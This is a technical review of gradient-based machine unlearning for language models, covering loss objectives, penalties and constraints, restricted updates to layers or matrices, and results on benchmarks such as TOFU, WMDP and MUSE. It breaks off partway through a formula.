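# Gradient-based unlearning for language models with restricted parameter updates

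## How gradient-based unlearning works and what goes wrong when every weight may change

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose the effect of some of its training data without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, the demand comes from people who want their personal data erased under laws such as the European Union's GDPR, publishers whose text a model can recite, and safety researchers who do not want a chatbot to help someone build a weapon. A language model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, which training sets so that the model gives a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the training text. An engineer cannot simply delete a fact from the model like a record from a database, because each fact depends on many weights that other facts also depend on.

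Gradient-based unlearning changes a model's weights the same way training does. Training computes a loss, which is large when the model assigns low probability to the correct text. It then computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Moving each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its entry's sign lowers the loss. Unlearning runs this procedure briefly on the finished model, using a loss that is lower when the model gets certain text wrong.

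The engineer supplies a forget set of text examples whose influence or content the model should lose, and a retain set of examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. The ideal result is the model that training on everything except the forget set would have produced. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, therefore define the goal of unlearning as finding, among all the output distributions a method can reach, the one closest to the retrained model's. Retraining is too expensive to do routinely. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, put the cost at often millions of dollars for models such as Llama. In practice, then, nobody has the ideal model to compare against, which makes it hard to know whether a method has worked.

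### Measuring what a model has forgotten

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using a small set of fictitious facts. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, in tasks called Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10. Because the authors appear nowhere else, the experimenter can produce the ideal model with little compute by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

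TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the two copies. The truth ratio for each forget question is the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with all probabilities adjusted for length. The ratio is low if the model has learned the answer and nearer 1 if it has not. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two copies' distributions of ratios, and its p-value is the forget quality. Values above 0.05 conventionally count as meaningful forgetting. Unlearning can therefore fail if the model still favours the right answer, or if it gives that answer a lower relative probability than a model never trained on it would. The companion score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine results on the retained fictitious authors, real authors and general facts, so it drops towards zero if any one result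 does.

Extraction strength can be measured without a retrained model. For an n-token answer from the forget data, it is 1 − k/n, where k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs to complete the rest exactly. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) recommend extraction strength in *OpenUnlearning*, based on tests of twelve measures. They built 30 models that had seen the TOFU forget data and 30 that had not, and checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups. They also checked whether scores that indicated successful forgetting held up after rounding the weights and after further training. Extraction strength ranked first overall, with 0.85 out of 1. Word overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE), which many papers report, scored 0.70.

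The usual test for unlearning dangerous knowledge is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The experimenter starts with an ordinary pretrained model and has no retrained copy for it to imitate. The aim is to reduce accuracy on these questions to the level of guessing without changing accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions in many subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a typical current set-up, with papers from the hazardous fields as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. It checks MMLU mainly on topics close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, which is sensible because unlearning tends to damage knowledge close to its target.

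### Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO

Write p for the probability that the current model gives to an answer, given its question. The ordinary training loss is −log p. Gradient ascent changes the weights so as to raise this loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

average of log p over the forget set.

The hope is that this runs training backwards. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a number λ to set the balance:

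average of log p over the forget set − λ · average of log p over the retain set.

Maini and colleagues used λ = 1 and drew one retain example at random for each forget example, so that the compute needed for unlearning would grow only with the size of the forget set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Developers often tune chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget example as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. With p₀ for the probability under the original model, and β for a positive constant, it minimises

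average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ) over the forget set.

NPO's gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2pᵝ/(pᵝ + p₀ᵝ), where p is the probability the model currently gives the example and p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning. At the start p equals p₀, so the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 when p is a tenth of p₀, and to about 0.02 when p is a hundredth. NPO therefore has little further effect on examples the model has already forgotten. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In practice researchers add the same retain term as in GradDiff. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that increasing the weight of this term at first improved forget quality as well as utility. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of a normal answer while the forget term removes the particular fact, so the result roughly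 resembles a retrained model's answer.

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimNPO, which drops NPO's comparison with the original model and adjusts the answer's probability p for its length n. The loss becomes (2/β) · log(1 + p^(β/n)). These changes are meant to correct NPO's tendency to focus too much on answers the original model had barely learned and too little on those it had memorised well.

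### Collapse, collateral damage and forgetting that does not last

In all of these methods, as their inventors ran them, every weight may change. Three faults recur.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. As p approaches zero, log p falls without limit, so the optimiser can always lower it further, and the push on an example does not fade once the model has lost it. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. On Forget01, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated drastically. Early stopping is possible, but they found no pattern in when to stop. They also proved that for logistic regression, a very simple classifier, under certain conditions on the forget examples, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.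 Language models are much more complex than logistic regression, but the experiments are consistent with this result. On Forget05, Fan and colleagues found that gradient ascent reduced model utility from 0.62 to 0.00.

A retain term does not reliably prevent this. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) includes runs at three times the learning rate of the TOFU experiments, where gradient ascent took accuracy from 78.9 per cent to 0 on the forget set, from 65.5 to 0 on the retain set, and from 39.6 to 0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). With descent on the retain set added, retain accuracy still ended at 2.3 per cent and mathematics at 0. NPO left forget accuracy at 37.8 per cent and retain accuracy at 37.9, with mathematics down to 1.0. A milder run can preserve utility but forget little. In the TOFU results of Huang and colleagues, gradient ascent kept a utility of 0.633, against 0.635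 for the original Llama-2-7B, but its forget quality was only 0.014. Collapse depends on how far the updates go, and updates that go far enough to forget often damage the model's other abilities. Huang and colleagues also ran the same experiment with the sign of the forget term reversed, which makes the model memorise the forget set. At every weighting they tried, ascent moved the model further from its starting point than descent did and reduced utility more.

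Collateral damage, the loss of knowledge that the engineer meant to keep, can occur long before collapse. The forget loss alone determines the direction of a gradient-ascent step, so the step can also damage other facts that depend on the same weights. Maini and colleagues found that the damage was greater for knowledge more similar to the forgotten data. While they were using GradDiff to remove 5 per cent of the fictitious authors from Llama-2-7B, answers about the retained fictitious authors worsened sharply, those about real authors worsened less, and those about world facts hardly worsened.

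Model utility, the usual summary score, understates this damage. In the Forget05 results of Fan and colleagues, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.56 for GradDiff, 0.57 for NPO and 0.58 for SimNPO, but the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set falls from 0.98 to 0.42, 0.47 and 0.54, respectively. On world facts, the overlap stays at 0.88 or above. NPO's fading multiplier helps little early on because it starts at 1. Fan and colleagues found that in the first epoch, or pass through the forget set, NPO acts much like gradient ascent and loses utility accordingly. NPO also removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does, according to *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025).

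Unlearning also often produces forgetting that is easy to undo, or no forgetting at all. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes unlearned models that score close to zero on the standard TOFU measures but still give the sensitive information in other words. The paper's explanation is that probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one wording raises that of others, and under NPO much of the released probability goes to wordings with a related meaning.

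Someone with access to the model's internals can also recover unlearned knowledge without changing any weight. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes an attack by Łucki and colleagues that removed certain directions from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions returned to 64.7 per cent, against 64.4 before unlearning. The same work traced the effect of unlearning to between 0.9 and 2.4 per cent of the weights, and removing those weights restored at least 10 percentage points of hazardous knowledge for every method tested. So unlearning can make only shallow changes even when it may change every weight. Shankar and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path, rather than back along the path of training, and leaves most of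 the internal representation in place. Relearning tests, which briefly fine-tune the unlearned model to see whether the knowledge returns, support this conclusion. Many of the models that Dorna and colleagues tested regained the knowledge faster than a model that had never had it.

### Which objectives lead

A method that restricts which weights can change still needs a loss to train with, and much of a new method's apparent benefit can come from comparing it with a weak one. Dorna and colleagues again provide the most careful comparison. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and took the harmonic mean of three scores: how much the model had forgotten, how closely it resembled the retrained model under privacy attacks, and how useful it remained. SimNPO came first with 0.53. RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random direction,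 scored 0.52, NPO 0.15 and GradDiff 0.009. The retrained model itself scored only 0.58.

The ranking depends heavily on the privacy score. GradDiff forgot the most (0.97) and kept a utility of 0.79, but its privacy score was only 0.003 because it overshot. The model treated the forgotten authors so strangely that an attacker could tell they had been targeted. If privacy is left out, GradDiff leads with a harmonic mean of 0.87 on the other two scores, and SimNPO drops to sixth of the eight methods. Including privacy is surely right for a request to erase personal data, but the choice is much less clear for bioweapons knowledge, where nobody minds if the model is conspicuously ignorant. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes produce very different rankings.

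More recent papers mostly use SimNPO, NPO, RMU and GradDiff as their main baselines. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, includes all four. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) introduces ROSU, which has the best overall TOFU score under the OpenUnlearning procedure, ahead of these four methods. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) gets its best results on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, by adding a term to SimNPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that although SimNPO's loss is bounded below, nothing in it keeps the model close to the original, and reports a severe loss of utility even with a retain term.

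Results from different papers are hard to compare. On Forget05, Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO. In their TOFU results, Huang and colleagues report 0.007 for NPO and 0.017 for SimNPO on a model of the same family and size, with plain gradient ascent scoring between the two. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) attributes such differences to how baselines are tuned, and gives RMU as the clearest case because a badly chosen layer alone can change its result substantially. *Position* (2024) also criticizes the benchmarks, whose shared properties can produce misleading signs of progress. SimNPO with a retain term is a reasonable default baseline for a new method in 2026, and beating only gradient ascent or GradDiff is weak evidence for a restricted method.

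### Restricting the step

Let u be the unlearning gradient, that is, the gradient of whichever forget loss the engineer is minimising, and η the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. A plain step is

new weights = old weights − η·u.

A restricted step puts a filter P in front of u:

new weights = old weights − η·P·u.

If P changes nothing, this is the plain step. P can also be an update mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight, which freezes the weights marked zero. Or P can subtract the parts of u that point in certain forbidden directions, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to many weights. Low-rank adapters, small trainable pairs of matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, also fit the formula for small steps, with a P that changes as the adapter trains. Penalties on weight movement instead add a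 term to the loss that pulls the model back.

These refinements do not all address the same fault:

| Refinement | What it does to the update | Fault it is meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and limits on movement | Pulls weights or outputs back towards the original model | Collapse, and some collateral damage |
| Frozen layers or modules | Lets only chosen blocks of weights change | Collateral damage; also easy reversal, if the blocks really hold the knowledge |
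| Masks on single weights | Lets only weights with suitable gradients change | Collateral damage |
| Low-rank adapters | Allows only a narrow family of changes to each matrix | Drift from the original model, as well as computing cost |
| Removing conflict with retained knowledge | Subtracts the part of u that would raise the retain loss | Collateral damage on the retain set |
| Null-space projection | Removes every part of the update that would act on the inputs produced by retained text | Collateral damage on retained text and text like it |
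| Confining knowledge during training | Puts the target knowledge in known weights from the outset | Easy reversal |

Most of the effort has gone into limiting collateral damage. Under a fixed mask or projection, the negated loss that gradient ascent minimizes can still fall without limit along whatever directions the updates can take, so a restricted method still needs a bounded loss, a penalty or an early stop.

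Why the choice of P could matter is easiest to see with only four weights. Suppose that

u = (4, −3, 1, 2)

and that the retain gradient, the gradient of the ordinary loss on the retain set, is

r = (−2, −1, 3, 0.5).

For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient multiplied entry by entry with the change in the weights, and then summed. A plain step changes the weights by −η·u, so the forget loss falls by about η·(16 + 9 + 1 + 4) = 30η. For the retain loss the relevant sum is

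u·r = (4 × −2) + (−3 × −1) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 0.5) = −8 + 3 + 3 + 1 = −1,

and the retain loss changes by −η·(−1), which is to say that it rises by about η. The total conceals some large and opposite effects. The change in the first weight raises the retain loss by 8η on its own, and the changes in the other three lower it by 7η between them. With a filter P the same calculation applies to P·u in place of u: the forget loss falls by about η·(u·Pu), and the retain loss rises only if r·Pu is negative. A good filter keeps u·Pu large without letting r·Pu fall below zero.

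The example illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence about language models. The four numbers are invented. In a real model, both gradients change after every step, and r reflects only the retain examples that someone chose to include.

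## Penalties and constraints that limit how far the model moves

The mildest restriction leaves every weight trainable but puts a price on movement. The engineer minimises

forget loss + λ · penalty,

where the penalty is zero for the original model and grows as the model departs from it, and λ sets the price. The common penalties differ in what they count as a departure.

A KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) looks at outputs. At each position in a retained text, the original model gives every possible next token v a probability p₀(v), and the current model gives it p(v). The penalty is

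average over retained positions of Σ p₀(v) · log(p₀(v)/p(v)),

with the sum running over all tokens v. The retain term in GradDiff depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next. The KL penalty covers the whole distribution, and its gradient is zero at the start, so it resists change without training the model further on the retain set.

A squared-distance penalty looks at the weights themselves. With wᵢ for the current value of weight i and wᵢ⁰ for its original value, it is

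Σ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)².

A penalty on total distance from the original weights needs no retain data, but it treats changes to important and unimportant weights the same. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, instead look for the smallest weight change that prevents the model from generating a given list of words. Total distance is a crude target, though, because it doesn't measure which weights changed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an unlearned model resists relearning when its update concentrates on weights critical to the forget set and avoids those critical to retained data.

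The Fisher-weighted version gives each weight its own price:

Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)².

Fᵢ, the Fisher information of weight i, is the average, over texts drawn from the model, of the squared gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to that weight. It is large where a small change to the weight would alter the model's predictions a lot. The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. As *SUV* (2025) notes, storing it takes memory proportional to the square of the number of weights, so engineers use an approximation, typically one number per weight computed from real texts. If the retain set held a single example with the gradient r = (−2, −1, 3, 0.5) used earlier, the four values would be 4, 1, 9 and 0.25, and moving the third weight would add 36 times as much to the penalty as moving the fourth by the same amount. For small changes, half of the sum in the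 penalty, computed with the full matrix, approximates the KL divergence. The Fisher penalty therefore roughly approximates the KL penalty, and the engineer can compute the Fisher values, which take the most computation, once in advance.

The method comes from continual learning, where it is called elastic weight consolidation. The choice of texts for estimating F matters. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) uses the forget set because it has no retain set. In language models, however, weights with high Fisher information on the forget set are important for generating the forgotten text, according to *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024). Unlearning presumably has to change those weights, so F should be estimated from retained text.

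An L1 penalty charges for the absolute size of each change:

Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰|.

An L1 penalty on the weight changes pulls each weight back towards its original value with the same strength whether the change is small or large, so a weight stays put unless its gradient exceeds λ in magnitude. With the earlier unlearning gradient u = (4, −3, 1, 2) and λ = 2.5, only the first two weights would start to move. The result resembles an update mask set during optimisation. A related earlier method, the "sparsity-aware" unlearning of *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023), encourages zeros in the model's weights rather than in the changes to them.

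### Why a fixed penalty weight is hard to set

An engineer usually wants to cap the damage, for example by letting the retain loss rise by at most 10 per cent. The penalty weight λ instead sets how heavily damage counts against forgetting, and nobody knows in advance how much damage a given λ will allow. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of a network in which at least half the weights had to be zero. Finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven full training runs. A penalty weight chosen for one model or task also tends not to suit another, because the losses have different scales.

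For some problems, no λ works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x. When λ is below 1, its minimum is at π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. When λ is above 1, its minimum is at 0, where cos x is largest. No value of λ gives π/6. Minimising a weighted sum misses solutions wherever the trade-off curve is concave, and the curve between forgetting and retention may have concave sections.

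*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami et al., 2025) adds an objection specific to unlearning. The retain loss is already low when unlearning starts and only needs to stay low. A GradDiff-style retain term keeps reducing it, which can overfit the model to the retain set and hinder forgetting.

### Turning the retain loss into a constraint

Their method, primal-dual unlearning (PDU), states the requirement directly:

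minimise the forget loss, subject to retain loss ≤ ε,

where ε lies a chosen percentage above the original model's retain loss. Training minimises

forget loss + λ · (retain loss − ε),

but λ, now called a multiplier, changes as training proceeds:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (retain loss − ε)).

When the retain loss exceeds the threshold, λ rises and the next updates do more to reduce that loss. When the retain loss is below the threshold, λ falls, possibly to zero, and the updates concentrate on forgetting. PDU holds λ fixed for the first few epochs and then alternates between updating the weights and updating λ. The mathematical guarantee behind this scheme requires losses that are convex in the weights, and neural network losses are not. Entesari and colleagues rely on the argument that large networks are flexible enough for the guarantee to hold approximately.

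PDU's forgetting loss is the squared gap between the model's largest logit and its average logit, where logits are the raw scores the model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. The loss is zero when every token is equally likely. On TOFU's Forget10 task with Llama 3.1 8B, PDU scored 0.960 for forgetting and 0.725 for utility, against 0.900 and 0.657 for RMU. The retrained model scored only 0.693 for forgetting, so PDU forgot far more than the ideal. PDU's limit on the retain loss does not guarantee that the model can still answer questions about retained knowledge. On MUSE's news articles, word overlap on retained knowledge fell from 0.555 to 0.397 in Llama-2-7B, lower than for any of the four rival methods, although PDU also forgot the most.

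*SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) instead constrains the forget loss, minimising the retain loss while requiring the forget loss to reach a set level. The multiplier can therefore fall to zero once the model has forgotten enough, and forget updates then stop. SAUL also includes a flatness penalty, meant to keep the result stable under small weight changes. On Forget01 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, its average score on retained authors, real authors and world facts was 72.8 out of 100, compared with 57.3 without the multiplier. Most of the difference came from questions about real authors (71.4 against 41.4), which are close to the forgotten material but not part of it. PDU scored 66.2 and still revealed 8 per cent of the forgotten answers. On WMDP, however, SAUL's MMLU accuracy of 0.542 was practically the same as the 0.540 of BLUR, an earlier method without such a stopping rule.

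### BLADE

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) also constrains the retain loss, and combines this with a forget loss that switches itself off. It trains only low-rank adapters, about 0.2 per cent of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. The constraint's threshold, ε, is a chosen multiple of the model's average retain loss at the start.

1. **Repair.** The optimiser takes three ordinary descent steps on retained text, at a relatively high learning rate, to undo damage from the previous round.
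2. **Measure forgetting.** For each token position in the forget text, the method computes the entropy H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), which is high when the model is unsure what comes next. The forget loss is the average of max(0, 0.7 · log V − H), where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For V = 32,000, the loss at a position reaches zero when the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among about 1,400 tokens. From then on that position contributes no gradient.
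3. **Take one forget step.** On a fresh batch of retained text, let d be the retain loss minus ε. The optimiser takes one small step to reduce forget loss + λ·d + (ρ/2) · max(0, d)², with ρ = 0.1.
4. **Update the multiplier.** If d is positive, λ rises by ρ·d. Otherwise it falls by a tenth of ρ·|d|.

The squared term in step 3 makes this an augmented Lagrangian. *AL-CoLe* (2025) explains that, under mild conditions, the augmented form restores the guarantee that ordinary multipliers lose when the problem is not convex. In the cosine example, a large enough squared term turns the missing solution into a minimum. The lopsided rule in step 4 is meant to prevent the oscillations that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues saw in PDU. The rise in λ is slow to reverse, not permanent as they describe it. A violation of 0.5 adds 0.05, and ten rounds that meet the constraint with 0.5 to spare remove it.

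The BLADE experiments used TOFU, MUSE and KnowUndo, a benchmark of copyrighted and private text. The scores below are harmonic means that combine forgetting with retained knowledge or ability.

| Test | Retrained model | SimNPO | PDU | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU Forget01, 1B model | 0.655 | 0.240 | 0.690 | 0.808 |
| TOFU Forget05, 1B model | 0.676 | 0.248 | 0.740 | 0.800 |
| TOFU Forget10, 1B model | 0.677 | 0.255 | 0.797 | 0.803 |
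| MUSE Books | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.600 | 0.818 |
| MUSE News | 0.660 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.544 |
| KnowUndo copyright | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.442 | 0.477 |
| KnowUndo privacy | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.605 |

BLADE's margins over SimNPO on TOFU mean little because SimNPO ran on default settings that hardly unlearned anything. On Forget01, the model still gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of 0.86. PDU, whose settings varied by benchmark, is a fairer comparison, and on a 3-billion-parameter model it narrowly beat BLADE on Forget05 and Forget10. BLADE's clearest advantage over PDU is stability. On MUSE News, PDU's score fell to 0.005 with a forget set four times as large, and to 0.02 after two successive unlearning requests. BLADE's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 with the larger set and through four successive requests.

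The scoring also rewards unlearning too much, which is how BLADE can outscore the retrained model. On a privacy test where zero means a match with the retrained model, BLADE scored between 50 and 88 on the three TOFU tasks, in the direction that nominally indicates excessive unlearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues interpret this as clean forgetting because utility held up. But for a request to erase personal data, it looks like the problem that ruined GradDiff's privacy score in tests by Dorna and colleagues, where the model knew conspicuously little about the data it was meant to forget.

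Changing one component at a time on MUSE Books, with a single random seed, gave these results:

| Change to BLADE | Overall score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.823 | 0.658 |
| No repair steps | 0.819 | 0.631 |
| No ceiling on entropy | 0.780 | 0.604 |
| Forgetting and repair swapped | 0.506 | 0.651 |
| All weights trainable | 0.459 | 0.306 |
| No multiplier or squared term | 0.233 | 0.092 |
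| Gradient ascent as forget loss | 0.160 | 0.060 |
| NPO as forget loss | 0.009 | 0.662 |
| PDU's forget loss | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The constraint is essential. The repair steps made almost no difference here, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that they helped consistently on MUSE News. Even with the multiplier in place, the model lost nearly all its retained knowledge under gradient ascent or PDU's forget loss. With NPO, it failed to forget and could still recite the books almost perfectly. Making all weights trainable more than halved retained knowledge, so much of the protection seems to come from the adapters. That comparison may be unfair to full training, which usually needs lower learning rates than adapters do.

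BLADE still requires a threshold for the retain loss to be chosen by hand. The threshold was 0.85 times the starting retain loss on TOFU and 3.2 times on the other two benchmarks, so the model had to improve on retained text on TOFU, while elsewhere the loss could more than triple. The score was not very sensitive to this choice on MUSE Books, where varying the multiple from 0.75 to 3.2 changed it by no more than 0.07. A constraint also does not make the forgetting last. One epoch of fine-tuning on the forget set cut BLADE's TOFU score by 69 per cent on average, and PDU's by 61 per cent.

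MUSE News is hard for every method, probably because its forget and retain articles both come from the BBC. The word-frequency similarity between the two sets is 0.957 out of 1, compared with 0.391 for MUSE Books. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that, beyond a certain level of difficulty, no single update can meet both a forget and a retain requirement, so no setting of the multiplier can avoid the damage.

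### What an average over the retain set leaves out

A KL penalty or a retain constraint acts on an average. Suppose a retain set has 1,000 examples with an average loss of 0.10, and the engineer allows that average to rise to 0.12. The model can meet this limit if loss rises by 2 on ten examples and stays the same on the other 990. On those ten, the probability of each correct token falls to about a seventh of what it was.

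The damage tends to concentrate on knowledge close to the forgotten material, as it did on TOFU, and both *GONE* (2026) and *RA$^2$* (2026) report that overall scores can hold up despite it. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) respond by sampling retain examples near the forget set more often during training, which helps only if the retain set contains such examples.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, show why omissions from the retain set matter even when training on it works perfectly. They analyse a logistic regression classifier trained on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the entire retain set. In the limit, its predictions match the retrained model's on every retained example but can still differ on new inputs that share features with the forget set. Their experiments use image classifiers rather than language models,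 but a language model's retain set is a far smaller sample of what the model knows.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such losses in language models. They tested unlearning methods including gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO and RMU. For the first two, the forget set was 50 harmful examples about subjects such as weapons and drugs, and the retain set was 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set and trained another model to generate questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. The original model could answer these questions. Unlearned models gave answers of the lowest quality to up to 75.2 per cent of the keyword questions and 98.7 per cent of the generated ones. The second figure comes from a deliberate search for failures, so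 it does not represent the failure rate in normal use. When they added the failed questions to the retain set and ran unlearning again, new failures appeared elsewhere.

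## Updating only chosen layers, modules or circuits

A penalty protects retained knowledge only as well as the retain set represents it. Freezing part of the model depends less on the retain set, because frozen weights keep their values whatever the set omits. The protection is still incomplete, because changes in earlier layers can alter a frozen layer's input and therefore its output. The engineer must also choose which blocks to train, and a bad choice can leave the target knowledge in the frozen part.

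The blocks follow the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector. Zephyr-7B, the model in many WMDP experiments, has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The attention module consists of parallel units called heads. Their query and key matrices determine which positions to read from, and their value and output matrices determine what to copy. The MLP uses an "up" matrix and, in most recent models, a "gate" matrix to compute the activations of thousands of hidden neurons from the vector. A "down" matrix then turns these activations into the MLP's addition to the vector.

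### A few layers chosen in advance

RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, updates only three adjacent layers, ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. Both of its losses use the model's vectors at layer ℓ. The forget loss is the squared distance between these vectors on hazardous text and a fixed target vector. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and original vectors on ordinary text. *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026) gives ℓ as 7 for Zephyr-7B.

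Most of this restriction is automatic, because layers after ℓ don't affect the vectors at ℓ and so have zero gradient. Only the layers before ℓ−2 have to be frozen deliberately. Li and colleagues justify freezing them by saying that training three layers was sufficient and saved enough memory to unlearn a 34-billion-parameter model.

The first version of the method, called CUT, used the same three layers but took its target from the difference between the model's vectors for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject. On Zephyr-7B, it cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25, and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 58.5 to 57.0. On the larger Yi-34B, biosecurity accuracy fell from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent and MMLU accuracy from 72.9 to 69.0. Three other methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, but they also used different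 losses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the choice of layers.

Later work suggests that an early layer suits RMU's loss without necessarily being where the model stores hazardous knowledge. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that RMU was less effective at middle and later layers. Their Adaptive RMU adjusts the size of the target vector to the layer, which makes the method effective at most layers.

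A more systematic approach is to score every layer by its gradients. For each layer, *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) divides the length of the forget gradient by the length of the retain gradient. Its method, FOM-UL, trains the few layers with the highest ratios. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, FOM-UL adds the next layer in the ranking and continues training.

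The ratio compares the sizes of the two gradients but ignores their directions. In the earlier example, with u = (4, −3, 1, 2) and r = (−2, −1, 3, 0.5), suppose the first two weights form one layer and the last two another. The first layer scores 5/2.24 = 2.2 and the second 2.24/3.04 = 0.7, so FOM-UL would train the first. A plain step there lowers the forget loss by 25η but raises the retain loss by 5η. A step in the second layer lowers the forget loss by only 5η, but it also lowers the retain loss by 4η. A high ratio limits the worst case, since the retain loss can rise by at most η times the product of the two gradients' lengths, but it can't identify layers where forgetting doesn't raise the retain loss.

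Ranjan and colleagues compared three ways of applying gradient ascent with a retain term to a 1-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU. Scores are out of 100.

| Weights trained | Remaining memorisation | Distance from the retrained model on a privacy test | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 29.0 |
| All | 42.4 | 48.8 | 20.7 |
| Modules with large forget gradients (SURE) | 20.8 | 42.4 | 19.8 |
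| Layers with a high forget-to-retain ratio (FOM-UL) | 29.6 | 29.2 | 24.2 |

FOM-UL beat full training on every measure. SURE, which selects modules without using the retain gradient, forgot more than FOM-UL but retained less. Using the retain gradient therefore seems to preserve more utility but reduce forgetting somewhat. FOM-UL's utility still fell by about a sixth, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description, "close to the vanilla model".

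### Which matrices within a layer

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of updating different sets of matrices inside the layers of three small models, the largest with 1 billion parameters. They used MUDMAN, a method for making unlearning hard to reverse, which changes a weight only where the unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign. For each set of matrices, an automated search tuned the settings and rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than a small tolerance. They scored each set by the forget loss after a fixed amount of relearning, to measure how well the forgetting lasted.

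The gate matrices were the best target in the two models that have them, and the first MLP matrix was the best in Pythia-14M, which has no gates. Value, output and up matrices were possible alternatives. Updating the query, key and down matrices disrupted retained performance so much that freezing them worked better.

In both cases the best matrix is the one whose output goes into the MLP's activation function, σ, which gives a value near zero for strongly negative inputs. Sondej and colleagues think this explains the result, because only that matrix can switch a neuron off, and backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) cannot update a neuron that is off. The algebra supports them. For an input vector x, the activation of a neuron in a gated MLP is

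a = σ(g·x) · (v·x),

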